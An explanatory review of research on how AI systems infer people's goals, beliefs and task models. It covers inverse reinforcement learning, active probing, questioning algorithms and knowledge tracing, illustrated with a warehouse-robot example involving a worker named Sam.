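The problem has milder versions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier finding that an AI can imitate an expert's behaviour without identifying a unique reward function. Watching people in enough different environments could resolve much of this ambiguity if they always acted optimally, but more watching may not help once the observer allows for unknown errors in their reasoning.

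But people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few modest ones would let an AI infer the rest from enough data. For example, assuming that warehouse workers don't want to topple expensive robots rules out the fourth account of Sam.

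Another way to narrow the options is to watch people when their goal is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that used this method to estimate how reliably people choose and what they believe about how their environment works. If Sam's job sheet specifies an undamaged box in room B, a missing tuck is much better evidence about Sam's beliefs. The software could then use what it learned about them when it doesn't know Sam's goal.

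A wrong assumption can still badly mislead the AI. Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, but someone who doesn't know a rule makes the same mistake every time. If software assumed that Sam knew the arm rule and only slipped occasionally, it could take a long run of missing tucks as evidence that Sam wanted the arm out.

### What recent methods achieve

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, tried to infer one source of false beliefs, poor memory. Their simulated users were supposed to look at an object in one room of a small maze, remember it, and then walk to the matching object at one of two exits. At every step, each memory of the object had a fixed chance of being lost. Users with perfect memories looked once and went straight to the right exit. Those with a 70% chance of forgetting sometimes went back to check, and those who forgot immediately guessed without looking.

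The method tests 11 possible rates of forgetting, from 0 to 1. For each rate, it simulates many versions of what the user might remember, calculates what a sensible user would do with each, and compares this with what the user did. The average error in its estimate was 90% lower after 45 steps than after the first step, and 95% lower after 78 steps. But users with different rates can behave alike. In one run with a true rate of 0.4, the method gave substantial weight to both 0.4 and 0.6 for a time.

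Zhu and colleagues then used these estimates to guide an AI assistant. It rarely stepped in when users had good memories. It often reminded moderately forgetful users of what they had seen, and it told the most forgetful users where to go, because they would have forgotten a reminder right away.

These results show what watching can achieve under favourable conditions. All the users were simulated, and they followed the same model that the method used to interpret them. The method also had accurate descriptions of the maze and of how memories decayed built in, so it only had to estimate one number and the beliefs that followed from it. The users' false beliefs were about what they had seen, whereas Sam's are about how a machine works. Zhu and colleagues mention earlier work by Kwon and colleagues (2020) on users with perfect memories but inaccurate internal models, which is closer to Sam's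 case.

MindZero, the method developed by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, has been through a test with people. It trains a small language model to watch someone's actions and produce several guesses about their mental state, each with a probability. Nobody has to label the training data with what the person was really thinking. Instead, the model earns a reward that depends on how well its guesses explain the person's actions:

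reward = Σ *qᵢ* [log P(*a* | *mᵢ*, *s*) + log P(*mᵢ*)] − Σ *qᵢ* log *qᵢ*

Here *mᵢ* is one of the guesses and *qᵢ* is the probability the model assigns to it. The first sum is higher when the guesses are plausible and make the actions likely. The second term is higher when the model spreads probability over several guesses, which makes it less likely to settle on one too early.

In the household tasks, a larger language model estimates how likely and how plausible each guess is. Its prompts resemble those in *AutoToM* (2025), in which a language model judges whether a particular action is likely given a person's goal and belief. The prompts include the assumption of sensible behaviour as an explicit instruction that people act on their beliefs, and that any action out of line with a belief is very unlikely unless the person is trying to hinder someone.

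The plausibility check also prevents a version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Without it, the model could infer that a person wanted to move every object in the house, a goal that would make almost any action look likely. The check gives such goals a low score, just as it does for the goal of putting an apple in the dishwasher.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these guesses made a simulated helper better at fetching objects for someone doing household tasks. They measured speedup, which is the time the task takes without help divided by the time it takes with help, minus 1. With a simulated person, the trained model achieved a speedup of 19.1%, compared with 2.3% for the same model before training. The speedup fell to 10.3% when the model could make only one guess at a time, and to 5.2% without the term that rewards spreading probability over several guesses.

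Twelve people then did four household tasks. The table shows the average speedup compared with working alone.

| Model that inferred the person's goal | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after MindZero training | 19.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 23.4% |

A speedup of 19.7% means finishing in about 16% less time. Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose Google model without this training, did about as well as the trained model (the difference was not significant, p = 0.24). The training therefore made a small, cheap model competitive with a larger one that could already infer goals well enough to help. But results depended heavily on the task. In a simpler grid world, where a helper had to work out which two blocks a simulated person wanted to put together, Gemini-3-Flash produced no speedup. Its guesses kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked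 anything up in time. The trained models produced speedups of 23% and 24.5%.

The household helper only had to infer a goal. It knew the person was doing one of five kinds of task, such as setting the table, and every plate they picked up provided more evidence. It did not have to find out whether they had a false belief about how something worked. MindZero also improved answers to multiple-choice questions about people's beliefs, but those beliefs were about where objects were.

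### Acting to see how a person reacts

An AI can create a revealing situation instead of waiting for one. Drivers who want to change lanes sometimes edge over a little to see whether the driver beside them makes room. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) enabled a self-driving car to use this kind of test to find out whether a nearby driver was paying attention.

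The car uses Bayes' rule as before, but the likelihood of the driver's reaction now also depends on what the car does, so the car can choose actions that attentive and distracted drivers would react to differently. It looks for the action with the highest information gain, which is the expected fall in its uncertainty. If it starts with a 50% probability that the driver is attentive, its uncertainty is 1 bit. If the driver's reaction moves that probability to 90%, the uncertainty falls by about 0.53 bits, to 0.47. The car weighs information gain against its other aims, above all avoiding a crash.

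Sadigh and colleagues tested the method with eight people in a driving simulator, who either concentrated on the road or played a game on a phone. The car edged into their lane, braked slightly in front of them, or inched into a junction. It identified both attentive and distracted drivers significantly more accurately than a car that only watched. It also backed off when the driver seemed distracted. But its estimates were often uncertain. Averaged over both methods, the estimated probability of being attentive was .66 for attentive drivers and .34 for distracted ones.

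*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a robot that moves through a crowd and estimates each person's personality from how they walk around it. In simulations, probing reduced the error in these estimates by 29.2% and the robot's uncertainty by 79.9%, compared with passive watching. Because uncertainty fell much more than error, there is reason to check whether such a robot becomes more confident than its accuracy justifies. Ji and colleagues also had to make the robot's movements less aggressive to keep people comfortable.

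Probing can change what the AI is trying to measure. Sadigh and colleagues note that a cautious driver might become aggressive when a car keeps edging towards them. They did not test whether people would accept such probing. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, raises a related concern about newer vehicles that can clarify requests, explain manoeuvres and adapt to the driver's response. These vehicles help shape the behaviour they observe, so earlier findings about drivers' attention and trust may not apply to them unchanged.

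Squeaky could also test Sam by parking with its arm out and seeing whether Sam ordered a tuck, as long as it would refuse an unsafe move. This would create the case that never comes up when the arm is always in. But if Sam left out the tuck and Squeaky refused to move, Sam might learn the rule from the refusal, which would immediately make the software's new estimate out of date. Asking a hypothetical question avoids the physical risk, though it could also make Sam think about the arm for the first time.

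### When the person is trying to teach the AI

Ji and colleagues assume that people are not trying to influence the robot. That assumption can fail once people realise that a system is learning from them. In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners*, Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues (2018) studied users who choose their answers to steer such a system.

Their example resembles the game Twenty Questions. The user has a target word, and the system asks whether other words are relevant to it, one at a time. Each answer affects which word the system asks about next. Suppose the target is "violin" and the system asks about "wood". A user who takes the question literally might say no, because the connection is weak, but one who expects a yes to lead the system towards musical instruments might say yes.

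A system that takes every answer literally will misread such a user. Peltola and colleagues therefore gave the system a model of a user who teaches. This model uses the same exp(*βQ*) formula as noisy rationality, but *Q* now measures how useful the system's next question is likely to be if the user gives a particular answer. In effect, the system infers where the user was trying to steer it, so an answer about one word can also give it information about other words.

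In simulations, teaching by the user helped even when the system took the answers literally, and helped considerably more when the system's model accounted for the teaching. But a system that assumed teaching did much worse when the simulated user was simply answering truthfully. Peltola and colleagues therefore combined the two models and had the system learn from the answers how much weight to give each. The combined version performed about as well as a system that used the right model from the start.

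Ten university students and researchers then tried the combined version, each playing with 20 target words. They got better results with it than with the literal version, and the difference was significant after 12 questions (p < 0.01). The study was small, and the set-up was favourable because participants were instructed to help the system find the word as quickly as possible, which busy workers may have less reason to do.

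*Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) ranks user models by how much initiative they allow for, and places this work at the top. At the bottom, designers specify the user's behaviour in advance. Recommendation systems typically go a little further by learning the user's tastes, but they treat each reaction as passive data. Bayesian theory of mind assumes that the user plans, usually in an environment that does not adapt. Models at the top also assume that the user's plans take the system's learning into account.

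Sam might also do this if Sam knows that the software is learning from the orders. For example, Sam might order a crouch before a tuck, even though tucking also lowers the torso, to show that both rules matter. Software that took the orders at face value could wrongly conclude that Sam didn't know what tucking does.

To teach a system this way, users must be able to predict how it will respond to their answers. Peltola and colleagues therefore argue that designers should make interactive systems understandable and predictable to help the system learn, as well as to improve the user's experience. If users misunderstand how the system learns, their attempts to steer it may mislead it.

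## How can an AI work out which questions reveal a person's model of a task?

The most direct way to find out whether Sam knows the arm rule is to ask whether Squeaky has to tuck its arm before it moves. Grover and colleagues allow for such questions when the person is an expert who already thinks in terms of preconditions and effects. For everyone else, they propose a small hypothetical task in which the person gets a starting situation and a goal and works out how to get from one to the other. They support this choice with research on expert systems, which are programs that engineers built by drawing out specialists' knowledge. That research found that what specialists said about their work differed from how they did it. Sam, for example, might state the arm rule correctly and still forget to apply it.

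Asking only about Sam's goals would not be enough either. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) separates a person's beliefs about a task from the robot's actual abilities and constraints. It proves that the two can differ so much that no reward function that looks right under the person's beliefs will make the robot do what they expect.

### Two extremes instead of a thousand candidates

The method starts with a task model in which *n* rules are uncertain, which gives 2ⁿ candidates for the person's model. The software also has a full description of the current situation. It must identify the person's model with at most *n* questions.

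Comparing every candidate model soon takes too long, so Grover and colleagues work from two extreme models. The most constrained model makes tasks as hard as possible. It includes every uncertain precondition and every uncertain effect that makes a fact false, and it leaves out every uncertain effect that makes a fact true. The most relaxed model does the opposite. Squeaky, for example, can move only with its torso down and its arm in under the most constrained model, but in any position under the most relaxed one.

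Sam's model lies at one of these extremes or between them. Any plan that works in the most constrained model also works in Sam's, and any plan that works in Sam's also works in the most relaxed model:

plans(most constrained) ⊆ plans(Sam) ⊆ plans(most relaxed)

The cost of the cheapest plan, which here is its number of actions, runs the other way:

cost(most relaxed) ≤ cost(Sam) ≤ cost(most constrained)

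Both orderings hold as long as preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, never false.

These limits let the software draw a conclusion about one rule without knowing the others. Suppose the robot is in room A with its torso down and its arm out, and has to get to room B. The shortest plan takes at least two actions, tuck and move, even in the most relaxed model with the arm rule, and only one action even in the most constrained model without it. If Sam always finds the shortest plan, a two-action plan shows that Sam has the arm rule, and a one-action plan shows that Sam lacks it. The crouch rule makes no difference because the torso is already down.

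### When a question separates two models

A question distinguishes two models if people with those models would answer it differently. Their answers will reliably differ only if the question requires the action whose rule is uncertain. Suppose Squeaky could also reach room B on a conveyor belt. Sam might choose the belt with or without knowing the arm rule, so the answer would not reveal whether Sam knows the conditions for moving.

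Planning researchers call an action a landmark if every plan for a task must include it. Grover and colleagues show in their first proposition that the action under test must be a landmark in the model without the uncertain rule. If some plan reached the goal without that action, it would work in both models, so people with either model could give the same answer.

Finding landmarks is generally as hard as planning, so the researchers use a shortcut and make the action's effects the goal. To test a rule about moving, for instance, they ask how to get the robot into room B. The shortcut can fail if a combination of other actions can produce the same effects more efficiently. It also relies on the person choosing an optimal plan, since someone who takes a detour might avoid the action.

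When several rules are uncertain, the software also has to identify which one caused the answer. Suppose the robot's torso is up and its arm is out, and the software asks Sam whether "move" would get the robot to room B. Anyone who knows the crouch rule, the arm rule or both should say no, so three of the four candidate models predict the same answer.

The method isolates the arm rule by comparing the most constrained model with a copy that lacks only that rule. The plan has to work in the copy, which still contains the crouch rule, so the robot must start with its torso down. If the person then says no, the only possible cause is that their model includes the arm rule. The answers have the opposite meaning for an uncertain effect that makes a fact true. Such an effect makes the task easier, so a person says no if their model lacks it.

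For a fixed plan, this argument always holds if only preconditions are uncertain. Every candidate then predicts the same situation after each step, and the plan meets every condition except perhaps the one under test. Uncertain effects weaken the argument. Sam might know the arm rule but believe that an earlier action pulls the arm in, and so accept a plan that the software predicted Sam would reject.

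Tasks that don't specify a plan have a similar weakness. A task that is impossible in the most constrained model may be possible in a less constrained model that also contains the rule. To be sure that everyone who has the rule would answer "no", the software would have to check the least constrained model that contains the rule. Grover and colleagues instead block alternative plans by adding conditions to the question.

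### Three kinds of question

The software can ask about a rule in three ways, which Grover calls validation, planning and template questions.

| Kind | What the person gets | What the person answers | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | A start, a goal and a plan | Yes or no | The plan works without the rule and fails with it |
| Planning | A start and a goal | A plan, or "impossible" | Nobody who has the rule can reach the goal |
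| Template | A start and a goal | A plan | Every candidate has a plan, and the best plans differ |

All three can test the arm rule from the same start, with the torso down and the arm out. In the validation question, the software proposes "move" and asks whether it would work. A "yes" means Sam lacks the rule, and a "no" means Sam has it.

The planning question is whether Sam can get the robot to room B at all. The answer shows whether Sam has the arm rule only if Sam does not know about the tuck action. Someone who knows both will order a tuck first, so people will say the task is possible whether or not they have the rule. These questions are hard to construct because most environments offer some way to satisfy a missing condition.

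The template question makes use of this difficulty. Sam can give a plan whether or not Sam's model includes the uncertain precondition, so the software can look at which plan Sam gives. This requires another action that makes the precondition true. Tucking makes "arm in" true, so Sam will give the plan "tuck, move" if Sam thinks the arm must be in before moving, and "move" otherwise.

To test whether a person believes that an action has a particular effect, the software needs a question involving three actions: the action in doubt, one that requires the effect, and one that the person is known to believe produces it. Suppose the software knows Sam believes that moving requires a lowered torso and that crouching lowers it, but not whether Sam believes that tucking lowers it too. The software could ask for a plan that starts with the torso up and the arm out, and ends in room B with the arm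 in. Sam will answer "tuck, move" if Sam thinks tucking lowers the torso, and "tuck, crouch, move" otherwise.

Template questions can also save time because the software can combine several into one task. This works only if the actions do not undo or block each other and each action serves at most one of the purposes being tested.

### The crouch-and-tuck example

Grover and colleagues' main example combines the template questions for the crouch and arm rules. The robot is in room A with its torso up and its arm out, and the person has to get it to room B. The table shows the shortest plans for each candidate model. The answers depend on whether the person thinks tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

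| Rules in the person's model | If tucking leaves the torso up | If tucking also lowers the torso |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | move | move |
| Crouch rule only | crouch, move | crouch, move *or* tuck, move |
| Arm rule only | tuck, move | tuck, move |
| Both | crouch, tuck, move *or* tuck, crouch, move | tuck, move |

In the middle column, each model has a different answer, so one question identifies Sam's model, as Grover and colleagues report. But their definition of tucking matches the last column, where "tuck, move" fits three of the four candidates. The example therefore breaks the condition that no action should serve two purposes.

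Two separate questions distinguish all four models, whichever column is right. If the torso is down and the arm is out, the answer "move" means that Sam lacks the arm rule, and "tuck, move" means that Sam has it. If the torso is up and the arm is in, "move" means that Sam lacks the crouch rule, and either "crouch, move" or "tuck, move" means that Sam has it.

### How the algorithm builds a question

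An outer routine goes through the uncertain rules, starting with those whose actions are closest to the current situation. For each rule, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It takes the most constrained model and removes the rule under test.
2. It runs a standard planner to find a way to satisfy the action's remaining preconditions, and adds the action to the end of that plan.
3. It cuts the starting situation down to the facts the plan needs, and makes the action's effects the goal.
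4. It looks for other actions in the plan that produce part of the goal. It then requires their side effects to be absent at the end, so that they cannot replace the action under test.
5. It looks for actions that supply the fact under test along with another precondition of the same action, and puts that other precondition into the starting situation.
6. It runs the planner again to check whether the revised task still requires the action.

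Step 5 addresses the problem in the crouch-and-tuck example. Tucking makes both "arm in" and "torso down" true, so if the plan includes a tuck, the algorithm adds "torso down" to the starting situation. This isolates the question about the arm. The drawback of step 4 is that it requires some facts to be false, and for such goals the simple ordering between the most constrained and most relaxed models no longer holds automatically.

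The paper's pseudocode and text differ on what happens after step 6. The pseudocode returns the revised task if the action is still in the plan, and otherwise returns the original task with its plan. According to the text, the software should ask the person to judge a plan when the action is still there. The pseudocode fits the rest of the method better. If the action is no longer in the plan, a person could solve the task without it, so the software needs to specify the plan.

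Finally, the outer routine merges template questions whose plans do not interfere with each other. Because the method isolates each rule, the software can prepare the questions before the person arrives and ask them in any order.

### Tests with a reference model

Grover and colleagues tested the algorithm on four domains from the International Planning Competition: stacking blocks, operating planetary rovers, scheduling satellite observations and flying passengers between cities. They used the competition's definition of each domain as the person's model. They marked some of the real rules in each definition as uncertain and added an equal number of invented ones, and the algorithm had to tell the two apart by asking questions. The researchers averaged the results over ten runs.

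| Uncertain rules | Candidate models | Average questions | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 3.7 to 3.8 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| 6 | 64 | 5.4 to 5.6 | 5.6 to 7.9 |
| 8 | 256 | 7.3 to 7.4 | 12.2 to 13.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.3 to 9.4 | 25.6 to 29.5 |

The ranges cover all four domains, except that the researchers tested ten rules only with the rovers and satellites. In those two domains, going from four rules to ten multiplied the number of candidates by 64, but working from the extremes kept the increase in time to a factor of 12 or 13.

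The number of questions is close to the number of rules, but it could hardly have been lower. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve a set of equally likely candidates, so narrowing 1,024 candidates to one takes at least ten such answers. Only an answer that contains a plan can rule out more, and merging template questions saved just 0.2 to 0.7 questions on average. Merging was rare even though the software found plenty of template questions. With ten rules in the rover domain, it produced an average of 4.8 validation, 2.4 planning and 2.2 template questions. The researchers had expected fewer validation questions.

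A second test kept the number of uncertain rules in the rover domain at six and increased the number of objects from 8 to 29. The average time rose only from 7.9 to 9.1 seconds, and the number of questions hardly changed. A bigger warehouse with more boxes should therefore not cause much trouble by itself, but more uncertain rules would.

The reference model never misinterpreted a question, left out a rule or produced a longer plan than necessary. Grover asked people such questions in a later study.

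### What if the person's model is not on the list?

The method depends on Sam's real model being among the candidates. Suppose Sam lacks the arm rule but believes that Squeaky must lock its wheels first, a rule that is not on the list. When the software asks whether "move" would work with the torso down and the arm out, Sam says no because of the wheels. The software then wrongly concludes that Sam knows the arm rule.

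A control question could catch this mistake. Every candidate allows "move" when the torso is down and the arm is in, so a "no" would show that the list is missing something. The 2020 algorithm has no such check. Even a longer list of rules could not cover every possibility, because people may not organise their knowledge as preconditions and effects. Grover and colleagues note that education researchers have proposed several other structures, such as concept maps, but have not reached a general conclusion.

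*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) describes software that questions an AI agent, rather than a person, without relying on a hand-picked list of questions. The software considers every way each fact could appear in each action's preconditions and effects. Even two actions and five facts allow about 280 million models, so the software starts with partial models that leave most of these details open. If a partial model predicts a different answer from the one the agent gives, the software rejects it and every more detailed model that extends it. One rejection removes three models at the next level of detail, nine at the level after that, and so on.

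This works partly because the agent's answers are informative. The agent runs a plan in a simulator and reports how many steps it completed and the situation at the end. Grover and colleagues argue that such questions would overwhelm a person. Sam can easily say that a plan would fail, but may struggle to list every fact that would be true at that point.

In *On Model Reconciliation*, Ho and Tran (2022) developed a method for people that needs no list of candidates. The robot first proposes its best plan. The person can accept it, offer a shorter one, say which step would fail and why, or object that an explanation does not fit their model. The robot uses each reply to guess what the person's model is missing and suggests a correction.

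In their example, block A is on block B, and the goal is to have B on A. The robot proposes four steps: take A off B, put A down, pick up B, and stack it on A. The person thinks stacking B on A is enough. The robot explains that it has to be holding B first, so the person suggests picking B up and then stacking it. The robot then explains that it can't pick up B while something is on top of it, and the person accepts the original plan.

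The person still has a false belief about taking one block off another, but the robot cannot detect it because it does not change the length of the best plan. The robot discovers it only in a different problem. This kind of dialogue therefore finds the misunderstandings that matter for the plan under discussion and may miss others. It also corrects the person, which Grover and colleagues' questions do not aim to do.

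Ho and Tran tested the method on 12 problems in three domains, with a simulated person whose model they had altered in six ways. The dialogues took one to seven rounds, and the final explanations matched those of earlier systems that were given the person's model from the start. But the method was usually slower, and its longest run took 4,124 seconds (about 69 minutes), nearly all of it spent on planning.

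### What if the person plans badly or is unsure?

Template questions depend most on the assumption that the person plans optimally. Someone who thinks that Squeaky can drive with its arm out may still tuck it in out of habit. The software would wrongly infer from the extra action that this person thinks the arm must be in. Validation questions are safer because the person only has to check a plan, not find the shortest one. Grover and colleagues left handling suboptimal plans to future work. Ho and Tran kept the assumption, since their simulated person also calculates optimal plans.

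The 2020 method also treats each answer as final, even if the person is unsure. The uncertain models that Sreedharan and colleagues describe are less rigid because each possible rule has its own probability. They can also include uncertain starting facts and goals.

Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, update probabilities over whole models during a conversation. When a person is confident in a statement to degree *p*, the models that agree with it share a total probability of *p*, and the rest share 1 − *p*. Within each group, the models keep their relative probabilities:

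- If *m* agrees with the statement: new P(*m*) = *p* × P(*m*) / P(agree)
- If *m* disagrees: new P(*m*) = (1 − *p*) × P(*m*) / P(disagree)

P(agree) and P(disagree) are the total probabilities of the two groups before the update. Suppose Sam's four candidate models start at 25% each, and Sam is 70% sure that "move" would work with the torso down and the arm out. The two models without the arm rule rise to 35% each, and the two with it fall to 15% each. No candidate drops to zero, so later answers can still reverse the conclusion.

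People use confidence ratings differently, so Tang and colleagues added a curve that converts ratings into probabilities. The method fits the curve to each person using earlier rounds of the conversation. They tested the method with 184 people who debated with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. In each round, participants rated the assistant's argument, chose a reply from three options, and ranked four views of the venue. The researchers then used the method to try to reproduce each participant's ranking.

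The method did significantly better than two earlier methods from argumentation research. The personal curve contributed less. It significantly improved on the basic update in rounds two to four (p = .047, .003 and .047) but not in round five (p = .43), and it did not significantly improve estimates of how much people believed individual arguments. Tang and colleagues have not yet used these models for planning, so their results do not show how well the method would predict the orders someone like Sam would give.

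### What if the person uses different words?

All the questioning methods described so far assume that the person and the software share a vocabulary, which Grover acknowledges may not be realistic. Sam might think of crouching and tucking together as "getting it ready to drive", and have no separate idea of either. A question about the torso alone would then force Sam to make a distinction that is not in Sam's mental model.

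Verma and colleagues' AI agent does not need to know the user's vocabulary, because the software can translate the simulator's state into the user's terms. An AI has no equivalent way to read the state of Sam's mind.

An AI can also do without an explicit model of the person's rules. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) train a simple labelling model to predict what information would help clear up a mismatch between a user and an AI agent. This labelling model may be enough to choose an explanation, but not to predict what Sam would order in a new situation.

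Language models make it easier to ask questions in ordinary words. *MINT* (2026) uses a symbolic tree to work out how gaps in an AI agent's knowledge, such as unknown objects or human goals, would affect its plan. A language model then turns the results into questions for a person. This focuses the questions on what matters for the plan, whereas the 2020 method tests every uncertain rule. Software that used a language model to question Sam would still have to translate Sam's replies into facts such as "torso down" and "arm in". If it took "ready to drive" to mean only that the torso was down, it could wrongly conclude that Sam did not know the arm rule.

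## How accurately do people answer, and when is a question worth asking?

Grover and colleagues' 2020 method treats every answer as correct, but people make mistakes. The more often they answer wrongly, the less an AI can learn from each answer and the harder it is to justify interrupting them. Chapter 6 of Grover's dissertation reports a later study in which people answered these questions.

### Thirty students in Sam's place

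In the study's scenario, a student played Sam, and the company was building a planner that could take over some of Sam's work. The planner did not have the warehouse's safety rules, so it asked Sam about them.

Each student first learned four of the six rules. All learned the crouch and arm rules. Half also learned that Squeaky can pick up only one box at a time and that a large box can stand only on another large box. The other half learned the two rules about lifting and carrying large boxes. To memorise the rules, the students picked the four correct ones from a list of eight three times, with feedback.

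Ten students then answered each kind of question: validation, planning or template. The questions covered all six rules, including the two that each student had not learned. Students also ticked the rules they had used for each answer.

| Kind of question | Questions per student | Correct answers | Correct rules ticked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 6 | 48 of 60 (80%) | 43 of 60 (72%) |
| Planning | 6 | 47 of 60 (78%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
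| Template | 4 | 30 of 40 (75%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |

These rates are too close to show that one kind of question works better than another. The 60 answers to the validation questions came from only ten people, and even if all the answers were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 88%.

Students' ratings did not differ significantly among the three kinds either. They tended to disagree that the questions were hard to understand or that their intent was unclear, with averages of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

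Grover also compared how long the students took. With three comparisons, the dissertation lowers the usual threshold for significance from .05 to .0167, to allow for the greater chance of a false alarm. Its table gives these p-values:

| Comparison | Total time | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Validation and planning | .052 | .052 |
| Validation and template | .064 | .0014 |
| Planning and template | .918 | .021 |

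Only one of the six values meets the corrected threshold, and it shows that template questions took longer per question than validation questions. The dissertation's text also describes the difference between planning and template questions as significant, and a caption describes all three differences in time per question as significant, but the table supports neither claim.

Even the one clear result calls for caution, because Grover calculated the time per question by dividing a student's total time by the number of questions. If two groups took the same total time, the group with four questions would appear to spend 50% more time on each question than the group with six.

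Grover concludes that the total time was about the same for all three kinds, so merging questions saved no time. But with only ten students per group and p-values of .052 and .064, there may be a real difference that the study was too small to confirm.

Validation questions caused a problem that the others avoided. They require the software to propose a plan, and a person could answer "no" because the plan seems odd, for reasons unrelated to the rule under test. In a pilot test, for example, a plan had Squeaky raise its torso before picking up a large box. The student had not learned the rule that made this step necessary and asked about it.

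The study shows that people can understand the questions and usually answer them as expected. It had no comparison group whose mental models the software estimated by watching them, and no group that was asked nothing. The students also didn't go on to work with Squeaky, so the study could not measure whether their answers improved teamwork. Of the 30 participants, 26 came from the computer science department and 14 had worked with robots before. Other people might find it harder to think through a robot's plan step by step.

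Grover also excluded two of the original 32 participants. A network fault had lost some of one student's answers, and the other student had finished in six minutes by answering "no plans possible" every time. A deployed system would have to detect careless answers like the second student's by itself.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

Grover asks about plans instead of rules because what people say can differ from what they do. The dissertation attributes this gap to the difference between explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, and implicit knowledge, which they use but can't state.

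The rules students ticked show part of that gap. Students gave 125 correct answers but ticked the correct rules only 114 times, so at least 11 correct answers came with the wrong rules. Some of these students may have applied a rule without recognising it on the list. Others may have guessed correctly, especially on the yes-or-no questions, where a guess has an even chance of being right.

A wrong answer is also hard to interpret. Grover counted an answer as correct if it followed from the rules the student had been taught. A student who had forgotten the arm rule would get that question wrong, but the answer would accurately show what the student now believed. A student who never learned the stacking rule might still assume from common sense that a large box shouldn't go on a small one. The 80% therefore measures how well answers matched the lesson, which is not quite the same as how well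 they matched the students' mental models.

Knowledge tracing, a method from tutoring software, uses two probabilities to account for answers that misrepresent what a person knows. *StanBKT* (2026) defines the slip probability, *S*, as the chance that someone who has mastered a skill answers incorrectly, and the guess probability, *G*, as the chance that someone who has not mastered it answers correctly.

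There are then two ways to answer correctly, as *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) explains: know the topic and not slip, or not know it and guess correctly. If *L* is the probability that the person knows the topic, this gives:

P(correct) = *L*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *L*)*G*

Bayes' rule then turns each answer into a new estimate of what the person knows. *Deep Knowledge Tracing and Dynamic Student Classification for Knowledge Tracing* (2018) gives the two updates:

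- After a correct answer: new *L* = *L*(1 − *S*) / [*L*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *L*)*G*]
- After a wrong answer: new *L* = *LS* / [*LS* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *G*)]

For Sam, "correct" has to mean the answer that someone who knows the rule would give. Suppose the software asks whether "move" would work with the torso down and the arm out. It's a slip if Sam knows the arm rule but overlooks the arm and says yes. Saying no without knowing the rule, perhaps out of general caution, is the equivalent of a lucky guess.

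These two errors can occur at different rates, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Suppose Sam is equally likely to know the rule or not. If *S* and *G* are both 20%, a "no" raises the probability that Sam knows the rule to 80%, and a "yes" lowers it to 20%. If *S* is 30% and *G* is 10%, Sam's answers are still right 80% of the time, but a "no" now raises the probability to 87.5%, and a "yes" lowers it only to 25%.

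After each answer, standard knowledge tracing also adds a chance that someone who did not know the topic has just learned it. If that chance were 10%, an estimated 20% probability that the person knows the topic would rise to 28%. Grover's method assumes Sam's model stays the same during questioning, and the dissertation leaves changing models for future work.

### How much can an AI conclude from one answer?

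The students' results suggest an accuracy of roughly 80%. Suppose again that the software starts with a 50% probability that Sam knows the arm rule, and that *S* and *G* are both 20%. One answer that suggests Sam knows the rule raises the probability to 80%. A second such answer raises it to 94%, and a third to 98.5%. If the first two answers conflict, the probability returns to 50%.

A method that accepts every answer as final does much worse. If the software asks once about each of six rules and each answer is right 80% of the time, the chance that all six are right is only about 26%, so its picture of Sam would usually contain at least one mistake.

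The figures for two and three answers assume that Sam's errors are independent, which may not be true when the same person answers repeated questions. If Sam thinks that "arm out" means only fully stretched out, that misunderstanding will affect every answer about the arm.

Suppose half of all errors come from people who misunderstand the question and get it wrong every time, while the rest are random. A single answer is still right 80% of the time, but two matching answers now raise the probability only to about 86%, and a third doesn't raise it further. The software could do better by testing the rule in a different way, for instance by asking a template question after a validation question.

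Information gain, which the self-driving car used to choose its manoeuvres, also shows how much such an answer is worth. The AI's uncertainty, or entropy, is *H*(*b*) = −Σ *b*(*m*) log₂ *b*(*m*), where *b*(*m*) is the probability it gives to each possibility *m*. For a question, this gives:

information gain = *H*(*b*) − Σ P(*y*) *H*(*b*ᵧ)

Here *y* is a possible answer and *b*ᵧ is the AI's set of probabilities after receiving it. When the software assigns a 50% probability to Sam knowing the rule, its uncertainty is 1 bit. A perfectly reliable answer would remove all of it. An answer that is right 80% of the time removes only 0.28 bits, leaving 0.72. A second such answer, if independent, removes about 0.18 more.

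At 0.28 bits per answer, the software would need many more questions than in the 2020 experiments, where about nine were enough to settle ten uncertain rules. Ten rules amount to 10 bits of uncertainty if each is equally likely to be in the person's model or not. Gathering that much information would take at least 36 yes-or-no answers, and many more in practice, because each repeated answer about the same rule adds less information than the one before.

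### Questions that people can answer

An AI can ask fewer questions if it chooses ones that people answer reliably. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, showed that information gain already favours such questions, because it can also be written like this:

information gain = the AI's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty when answering

In Sam's case, the software's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit, and the noise in Sam's answer accounts for 0.72 bits of it, which again leaves 0.28 bits. A question scores well if the AI cannot predict the answer but the person can give it with confidence.

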